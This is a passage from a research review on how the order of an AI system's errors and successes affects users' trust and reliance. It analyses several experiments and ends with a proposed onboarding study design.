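At the end, participants described how their trust had changed. Of the 28 trained people who saw the correct labels first, 21 wrote that their trust had fallen. Of the 27 who saw the incorrect labels first, only 8 reported rising trust, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Eleven expressed lasting distrust, and 5 wrote that their trust had fallen. One person noticed that the classifier had become much better but still distrusted it because the early misidentifications were "too scandalous".

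### What the trust ratings measure

These comments sound like evidence of lasting first impressions, but the main statistical comparison uses an average of eight trust ratings. The table shows the rating someone would give each time if she based it only on the share of correct labels so far.

| Images seen | Right labels first | Wrong labels first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
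| 15 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 35 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.17 |

Her two averages would be 5.8 and 2.0 on the experiment's scale from 1 to 7. The difference in average trust among the trained participants therefore shows that they noticed many of the errors, but not that early errors affected trust more than later ones.

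For the same reason, the lack of a clear difference among novices suggests that they probably missed most of the errors. Even without any bias towards early cases, novices who noticed the errors should have reported much lower average trust when the wrong labels came first. If they had noticed only one error in five, the averages would have been about 0.96 and 0.83, or three quarters of a point apart on the trust scale. A difference of that size could go undetected in groups of 28, so the novices may have noticed a few errors.

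The change in trust from the first rating to the last is also hard to interpret. Trained people's trust fell sharply when the right labels came first, but rose only slightly when the wrong labels came first. This may reflect how people use the scale, since a classifier that is right less than half the time may deserve hardly more trust than one that is always wrong. Suppose someone would give a perfect classifier a 7, one with 47.5% accuracy a 2, and one that is always wrong a 1. Her rating would fall from 7 to 2 if the right labels came first and rise from 1 to 2 if the wrong labels came first, even though the order had no effect on her final opinion.

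Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy after all 40 images avoid both problems. Trained people who had seen the right labels first gave significantly higher estimates than those who had seen the wrong labels first (p < 0.001). Someone who counted every label equally would have said 47.5% in either order. This is the experiment's best evidence of a primacy effect, and it agrees with the accuracy estimates in the cooking-video experiment. Participants also answered a trust questionnaire at the end, but the results were less clear. The effect of order just missed significance (p = 0.055), and there was no clear sign that order mattered more to trained people than to novices (p = 0.149).

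Even the accuracy estimates could differ because people missed more errors late in the session. Suppose trained people accept all the right labels and spot 90% of the wrong ones while they are fresh, but 70% once they are tired. On average, 21.1 of the 40 labels (53%) will seem right to them if the wrong labels come first, and 25.3 (63%) if the wrong labels come last. The two groups' estimates would then differ by about ten percentage points, even if everyone gave equal weight to every label they judged.

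Trust itself could have a similar effect, much as in Asch's explanation of primacy. After 19 right labels, a trained person might assume that a doubtful twentieth is also right. This would be a real effect of first impressions, but it would change what people notice rather than how much weight they give it. Participants also rated their confidence that each image's label was right. Comparing those ratings for the same wrong label in the two orders would show whether people missed more errors late.

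Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices may have trusted the classifier because they couldn't identify its errors, and that novices who could might react like the trained participants. That seems likely, but the groups differed in more than training. Computing students may expect more of an image classifier than entomologists do, or forgive it more readily. Researchers can isolate the effect of recognizing errors by telling a random half of the participants when the AI was wrong.

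### Telling people the outcome

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) had 1,511 participants predict whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date. Participants first judged 12 couples alone, then went through the same couples again with an AI system's predictions and could revise their own. After each revised prediction, about half of the participants learned what the couple had decided.

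Outcome feedback increased reliance overall, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The AI was better at the task than the average participant, so the feedback was mostly favorable to the AI. But when participants who received feedback had moved towards an AI prediction that was worse than their own, they relied on the AI less for the next couple of predictions. Participants without feedback showed no such drop after equally bad advice.

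This supports the idea that an error must be visible to reduce reliance. But the analysis was exploratory and covered only the next case, so it does not show how long the drop in reliance lasted or whether an earlier error would have caused a larger one. Feedback also made people's reactions more extreme. The share of predictions that went beyond the AI's advice rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%.

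Few experiments on people working with AI could have detected how users react to learning that the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies and found that only ten had any conditions with outcome feedback, and none had varied that feedback experimentally. In studies where people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, although that estimate is uncertain. Explanations may help mainly when people can check them against what happened.

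### Advisers that are always wrong

The four experiments by Jones and colleagues, published in November 2026, are the most direct test with language models. Over four conversations, the AI adviser established a good, mixed or bad record with each participant. In a fifth conversation, it argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants then adopted the adviser's answer.

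| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: language model | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: language model | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | | 16% |
| 4: language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
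| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

Experiments 1 and 2 used the same procedure except for the feedback, but ran at different times, so Experiment 3 randomly assigned its 420 participants to feedback or no feedback. It also made persuasion harder, because the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

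The language model's record again mattered only when participants received feedback. The one-line hints, which only stated an answer, showed the same pattern at a lower level. So people need to find out when an adviser was wrong to learn how reliable it is, but they do not seem to need a conversation with it.

In experiment 3, the 67% who followed a language model with a perfect record relied on it too much, because they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. They had some reason to follow it, since it had been right all four times, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Seeing a good record can therefore make users more likely to over-rely on the model when it next makes an error, while improving their decisions on average.

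Reliance started high in experiment 4, where people adopted the language model's answer in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them. A perfect record did not significantly raise this share in the main analysis, but a comparison that better accounted for whether the model's claims were true suggested a rise from 74% to 90%. In experiment 1, by contrast, agreement with the adviser that was always wrong fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth.

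Even so, 61% of the participants in experiment 1 followed that adviser in the last conversation, after learning of four errors in a row. On average, they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They felt unsure about the last question, so many may have thought a poor adviser was better than their own guess. Whether that was sensible depends on how firmly they trusted it at first. Suppose a user first believes the adviser is right 80% of the time. After four errors, she should still expect it to be right more often than not if her initial belief carries as much weight as at least seven observed cases (S ≥ 7). Someone who has used chat assistants for years could easily hold a belief that firm.

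Jones and colleagues did not set out to test order, but the advisers that were right half the time discussed their four questions in random order. In Experiments 1 and 4, 121 people who received feedback were assigned to a language model with this accuracy. If its two errors fell at random, about 20 of these people saw both errors first and about 20 saw both last. The data are public, so anyone could compare these two groups, but the groups are so small that the comparison could reveal only a large order effect.

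### Doubting the answer but not the adviser

People without feedback resisted many of the false claims. During the first four conversations of experiment 2, they accepted the adviser's answer 83% of the time when it was always right, but only 53% of the time when it was always wrong. They also rated the always-wrong adviser as making more mistakes. Yet by the fifth conversation, the two advisers were equally persuasive.

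Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, noticing that something is wrong with an answer isn't always enough for an early failure to affect later reliance. The user must also take the failure as evidence that the system is unreliable. Even feedback does not guarantee a reaction, since people in the work of Biswas and colleagues left most of their belief reports unchanged after learning the outcome.

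The design of the experiments may also have made advisers unusually hard to judge. People often judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, a user is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

h × a + (1 - h) × (1 - a)

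If a user is right 90% of the time, she will agree with a 95% accurate AI on 86% of questions and with a 50% accurate AI on half. If she is right 50% of the time, she will agree with any AI on half the questions, so she can't judge its accuracy from how often they agree.

Jones's participants answered only 49% of the initial questions correctly in experiments 1 and 2. The experimenters also ensured that every adviser agreed with two of the participant's four confident answers and disagreed with the other two. Without feedback, participants therefore couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one by how often it agreed with their confident answers. People who know their subject would have more knowledge to judge advice by, as the trained entomologists did, so the experiments probably understate how much they can learn without feedback.

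### Disagreements that look like errors

An AI's agreement with users can also mislead them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had 301 people predict speed-dating decisions with help from one of three models. Most people felt confident about the first 20 cases. Each model was right on 70% of these cases, but one gave the same answer as most people on 40% of them, another on 70%, and the third on 100%. Participants received no feedback.

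All three models then gave identical advice on ten harder cases. Participants whose first answer differed from a model's advice were more likely to switch to that advice if the model had agreed with most people on all the earlier cases than if it had agreed on 40% of them. The difference was about half a standard deviation. In another experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect on reliance. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) likewise found that, without feedback, the trust people reported in an adviser depended on how often it agreed with them, not on how accurate it was.

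When users get no feedback, the early failures they perceive are therefore often just disagreements about things they feel sure of. An AI system that corrects a new user's misconception may make as bad an impression as one that gets a simple fact wrong, while one that shares the misconception may make a good impression. Lu and Yin didn't vary the order of agreements and disagreements, so their results show what people count as a failure but not whether early failures have more effect than later ones.

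### When expertise is not enough

Specialists also miss AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

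Experience helped, but most of the wrong suggestions still led even the very experienced radiologists to a wrong rating. Those errors can hardly have lowered their opinion of the system. The good start may have made the errors harder to notice, but the experiment can't show this because every radiologist had the same good start. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which wrong AI output did less damage, reducing accuracy by 4.3% among qualified radiographers and 9.6% among students.

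Feedback was not enough for physicians to tell that the AI was wrong in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). In one experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physicians saw whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, because patients in both groups recovered 70% of the time with the drug and 20% without it.

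The physicians treated 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups. They also rated the AI's classification as fairly reliable, at 3.65 out of 5.

The physicians' own decisions produced evidence that seemed to support the AI. Because they gave the drug to more of the patients the AI had classified as sensitive, about 65% of that group would recover, compared with 48% of the other group. Physicians learned what happened to each patient, but not whether the AI had classified that patient correctly. To discover the error, they had to compare only the patients they had treated, about 27 in the "sensitive" group and 17 in the other, who recovered equally often.

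## What to show first when people are introduced to an AI system

Practice cases for new users can show the system's strengths first, its weaknesses first, or a mix of the two in their true proportion. The table gives the user's final belief about the system's accuracy for each order under each of the three views, using the earlier set of 20 cases with four errors. The system's true accuracy is 0.80. In the mixed order, the errors are cases 3, 8, 13 and 18.

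| View | Weaknesses first | Mixed | Strengths first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impressions last | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| The latest errors count most | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Users mostly learn sensibly | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Mixing successes and failures is the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know which view is right, because all three users end up at 0.77 or 0.78. A designer who shows weaknesses first to make users careful assumes that first impressions last. If the latest errors count most, this order will make users more trusting, since it ends on 16 successes in a row.

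Shuffling the cases does not guarantee that the errors are spread evenly. With four errors among 20 shuffled cases, about one user in six will see at least two errors in the first four. A designer can avoid this by putting one error at a random place in each block of five.

### Which mistake costs more

In the cooking-video experiment, students who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated its strengths. Nourani and colleagues suggest that designers show errors early if limiting users' mistakes matters more for the task, and strengths early if giving users an accurate picture of what the system does well matters more.

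The choice also depends on how often the system is right. Suppose its accuracy is a, and that showing weaknesses first lowers the share of wrong answers users accept by d but raises the share of right answers they reject by u. This order is worthwhile if

(1 - a) × d × (cost of accepting a wrong answer) > a × u × (cost of rejecting a right one)

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and showing users its weaknesses first lowers the share of wrong answers they accept from 50% to 40% but raises the share of right answers they reject from 10% to 15%. For every 100 answers, users would accept two fewer wrong ones and reject four more right ones. Showing weaknesses first would then help overall only if accepting a wrong answer did more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the system were right 97% of the time and users' behaviour changed in the same way, accepting a wrong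 answer would have to do more than 16 times as much harm.

Medicine is the usual example of a field where over-reliance does more harm than under-reliance, but under-reliance can be dangerous there too. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that designers should guard against over-reliance first, because a health worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. However, if a nurse dismisses a correct warning that a patient is deteriorating, the patient may die. The risks to the developer can also differ from the risks to the patient. *Adjust for Trust* points out that a company may worry more about over-reliance because it could be liable for the result.

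### Practising on the AI's faults

Onboarding can also ask people to look for the AI's faults themselves. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested this at Delft University of Technology with 234 online participants who tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone first judged ten reviews, answering each one alone and then again after seeing an AI system's advice. The system was right on eight of the ten, but participants got no feedback.

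Three groups then debugged the system on eight more reviews. They corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, said whether its advice was right, and received feedback on both. One group saw the wrong advice first, another saw the right advice first, and the third saw the advice in random order. A control group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary cases. Finally, everyone judged ten more reviews with advice that was again right 80% of the time.

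Gaole He and colleagues expected debugging to make people's reliance on the AI more appropriate. The table compares the ten reviews before the debugging with the ten after it. The last two rows count only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Measure | Debugging groups together | Group that saw wrong advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% → 63% | 68% → 63% |
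| Right advice rejected | 62% → 70% | 57% → 71% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 36% → 39% | 41% → 39% |

People relied less on the system's advice, but mostly when that advice was right. He et al. suspect that seeing the system's weaknesses early caused this, and warn tutorial designers against giving users a bad first impression of the system.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Participants had already worked with the system on ten reviews, so the debugging phase did not create their first impression of it. The order of the debugging cases had no significant effect. The change in reliance also did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the control group, so tiredness may have caused some of the decline, especially since sessions planned for 30 minutes took 51 on average.

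Reliance fell most in the group that saw wrong advice first, but that group had started from a higher level. The averages imply that the other participants rejected about 64% of correct advice before debugging and 70% afterwards, so by the final ten reviews the group that saw wrong advice first was rejecting correct advice about as often as everyone else.

The proportion of errors is a more likely problem. Half of the advice in the debugging phase was wrong, compared with a fifth in the rest of the experiment. He and colleagues chose the higher rate to encourage a critical attitude and to avoid revealing the system's real accuracy. But someone who believed the system was right 80% of the time, with S = 10, would lower her estimate to 67% after four right and four wrong answers in any order. If designers add extra errors to practice cases for people to study, they should tell users how common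 errors are in normal use.

Participants in this experiment also had little excess trust to correct. Before debugging, they estimated on average that the AI had been right on 5.8 of the ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. An exercise in finding faults makes more sense for people who overestimate a system.

### A reputation before the first case

People can form an impression of an AI system before they see any of its work. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) had 42 students do a mock job interview. Some days later, the students rated how concise and how anxious their answers were. They then read a description of an AI system, saw its ratings of their answers and rated the answers again.

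Researchers produced the system's ratings by hand, using the same method for everyone. Half the students read that a graduate student had built a "basic" model from 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta had built an "advanced" one, trained on 63 million news articles and then adjusted using interview transcripts.

Students who read the advanced description gave ratings closer to the system's (p = 0.007) and moved their earlier ratings further towards the system's (p = 0.004). They also agreed more with its written feedback (p = 0.031) and were more willing to apply it (p = 0.044), though these two results would not be significant after a strict correction for the study's six comparisons. Reported trust did not differ significantly. A team that only asked users about trust could therefore miss the effect of how it introduced the system.

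Chu and colleagues had no correct ratings to compare with the students' ratings, so the extra agreement may or may not have been over-reliance. The students also saw only 12 rated answers and never learned whether the system was right. If users do get feedback, the effect of a description should shrink as they see more cases. Suppose a flattering introduction raises a user's starting belief from 0.5 to 0.8, and she then sees 16 right answers and four wrong ones. Under equal weighting with S = 2, her final belief is 0.80, compared with 0.77 without the introduction. With S = 10, it is 0.80 compared with 0.70, so an introduction can matter as much as the order of the cases if people take it seriously.

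### Second chances

What people learn about an AI system during practice has to last until they use it for real tasks. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for the one home out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They could look through the homes themselves or ask an AI system for a suggestion. The two suggestions in a session were either both right or both wrong, and eight groups of participants covered every possible sequence of good and bad sessions.

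People who had one good session followed by two bad ones reported more trust, averaged over the three sessions, than people who had the good session last (p = 0.013). Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter, but the result is weak evidence of primacy because it is another average over the whole experience.

Among people who had two good sessions and one bad one, the order did not significantly affect average trust. When the bad session came first, trust recovered, and it rose again between the second and third sessions. Tolmeijer and colleagues had predicted that it would not recover.

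The study's figures on use allow a fairer test of whether first impressions last. By the start of the third session, four of the groups had experienced one good session and one bad one. On the next search, 58% of the 50 people whose good session came first asked for a suggestion, compared with 65% of the 52 people whose bad session came first. If first impressions had lasted, the people who started with a good session should have asked more often. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it gives no sign that a bad start made people less likely to ask for a suggestion four days later.

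The task may have made it easy to give the system another chance. Searching by hand was tedious, and people could check a suggested home against the requirements before submitting it. On that same search, people in these groups who asked for help and got a wrong suggestion submitted it only 6% or 7% of the time. The effect of a bad start might last longer when checking an answer takes as much work as producing one.

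A second chance also requires the user to come back. In the group that got bad suggestions in every session, the share who asked for help fell from 54% on the first search to 29% on the last, so most of these people would not have noticed if the developer had then fixed the system.

### Correcting an impression that has already formed

A system can also respond to a user's current trust, whatever caused it. In *Adjust for Trust*, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each decision. When the rating was below 5, the AI gave an explanation supporting its next answer. When it was above 8, the AI gave reasons its answer might be wrong.

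Among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31%, and showing counter-explanations when trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23%. Showing the explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

Most of these experiments used a simulated assistant, but one with 60 participants used Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta. When trust was low, participants rejected 44% of the model's right answers if it adapted to their trust and 65% if it did not. When trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers if it adapted and 56% if it did not. These percentages cover cases where the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

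When users' trust was high, making them wait ten seconds before they could accept or reject an answer also reduced over-reliance. A message telling distrustful users that the AI was thinking did not reduce under-reliance.

These methods improve the user's next decision, but the experiments did not test whether they also repair her underlying impression of the AI. If they don't, she might need the same help every time her trust is low. The methods also require an estimate of how much she trusts the system. Of five ways to infer trust from past interactions, the best had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and all five were poor at detecting moments of very high or very low trust. Asking users directly is more reliable, though few people would want to answer after every case.

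The thresholds also don't account for whether the trust is deserved. A trust rating of 9 may be sensible for a system that is nearly always right, and in that case a warning with every answer could do more harm than good. *Adjust for Trust* suggests comparing the user's trust with the system's reliability instead.

### When nearly every early answer is right

Most of the experiments on order used systems that failed often, but users of current models will mostly see successes first. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

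If errors occur independently at the single-try rates, between 44% and 67% of new users would see no error in their first 20 answers. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so easy everyday questions probably produce fewer errors. A user who tries a question once and gets a good answer has little reason to suspect the model might fail on a slightly different version.

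These users also tend to start with a high opinion of the system. Jones and colleagues found that people mostly followed a language model from the first conversation. An onboarding designer who wants to show weaknesses first would have to collect examples deliberately, and those examples would contradict both what users expect and most of what they later experience.

If a model is right 97% of the time, twenty practice cases with errors at their actual rate will usually contain one error or none, which is too few to teach anyone where the model fails. Yet the failures follow a pattern. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. Someone who learned this could check the model's reading of a picture more carefully and still accept its text answers, whereas a general bad impression of the model would make her doubt both.

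*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested whether lessons about a model's failure patterns help people anticipate its errors. The lessons improved people's predictions on questions from ten academic subjects but worsened them on questions from four others. Lessons about errors therefore need testing too, but unlike any ordering of cases, they can give people a reason to distrust particular answers.

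### A test a team could run

The practice phase should be separate from the test. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) is a recent example to follow. Its 577 participants first watched a generative AI tool produce diagrams, 10%, 30% or 50% of which contained errors, and the experimenters then measured reliance. People who had seen more errors were willing to pay less for the tool. To study the effect of order, a team would keep the number of errors the same and change only when they appear.

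The team could give three randomly assigned groups the same 20 practice cases, with the AI's errors first for one group, last for another, and one in each block of five for the third. Everyone should read the same neutral description of the system and learn that it will not change during the study. After each practice case, participants should find out whether the AI was right, because otherwise they may miss many of the errors.

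All groups would then work through the same 40 new cases in the same order, without feedback, so that they learn nothing more about the system during the test. For each case, they would give their own answer, see the AI's answer and confidence score, and then make a final decision. The cases would include ten each of right answers with high scores, wrong answers with high scores, right answers with low scores and wrong answers with low scores. Wrong answers with high scores are rare in a well-calibrated system, so the team has to include extra ones to measure how people respond to them.

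The team should then count how often people accept the AI's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones, separately for high and low scores. It should use only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. A single measure of agreement would not distinguish these two mistakes. Raees and Papangelis note that people can do well with an accurate system by complying with it, without telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

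*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows why the results may not carry over from one task to another. On visual puzzles, people who saw explanations from a language model often agreed with correct predictions but corrected the fewest wrong ones, although the differences in correction were not significant. On questions from a law school admission test, people who saw explanations agreed with the most correct predictions and corrected the most wrong ones. A team should therefore choose introductory cases from the work its users will do.

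The experiment needs more participants than most previous experiments on order have had. If the share of wrong answers accepted varies between people with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups with 80% power takes about 140 people per group, or 420 for all three orders. Analyzing high and low scores separately, or correcting for multiple comparisons, would require more.

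Two weeks later, participants should return for another 40 cases of similar difficulty. In between, they can use the system or ignore it, and the team should record how often they use it and what they see. This would show whether people avoid the system after a bad start. The team should also compare how many people in each group don't return, since those who disliked the system most may be the most likely to drop out.

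To choose an order, the team can weight each kind of mistake by how often people would have the chance to make it in real use and by how much harm it does. The weighting matters because the test contains far more wrong answers than normal work does. The best order is the one with the least total harm at the second test, provided the difference is larger than chance would produce.

Showing the AI's weaknesses first would be better if people introduced that way still accepted fewer confidently wrong answers after two weeks, and if rejecting some right answers did less harm than the mistakes they avoided would have done. Showing its strengths first would be better if it reduced the rejection of right answers by enough to outweigh any extra wrong answers accepted. It could also be better for preventing over-reliance if the most recent errors affect people's trust most. People who saw the errors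 last would then be the most careful, and a team worried about over-reliance should end the practice with errors.

If the groups differ on the first day but not after two weeks, the order matters only for decisions made soon after onboarding. In that case, the team should choose the mixed order for longer use. It should also choose the mixed order if the groups show no reliable difference, because that choice doesn't require knowing whether early or late cases count more.
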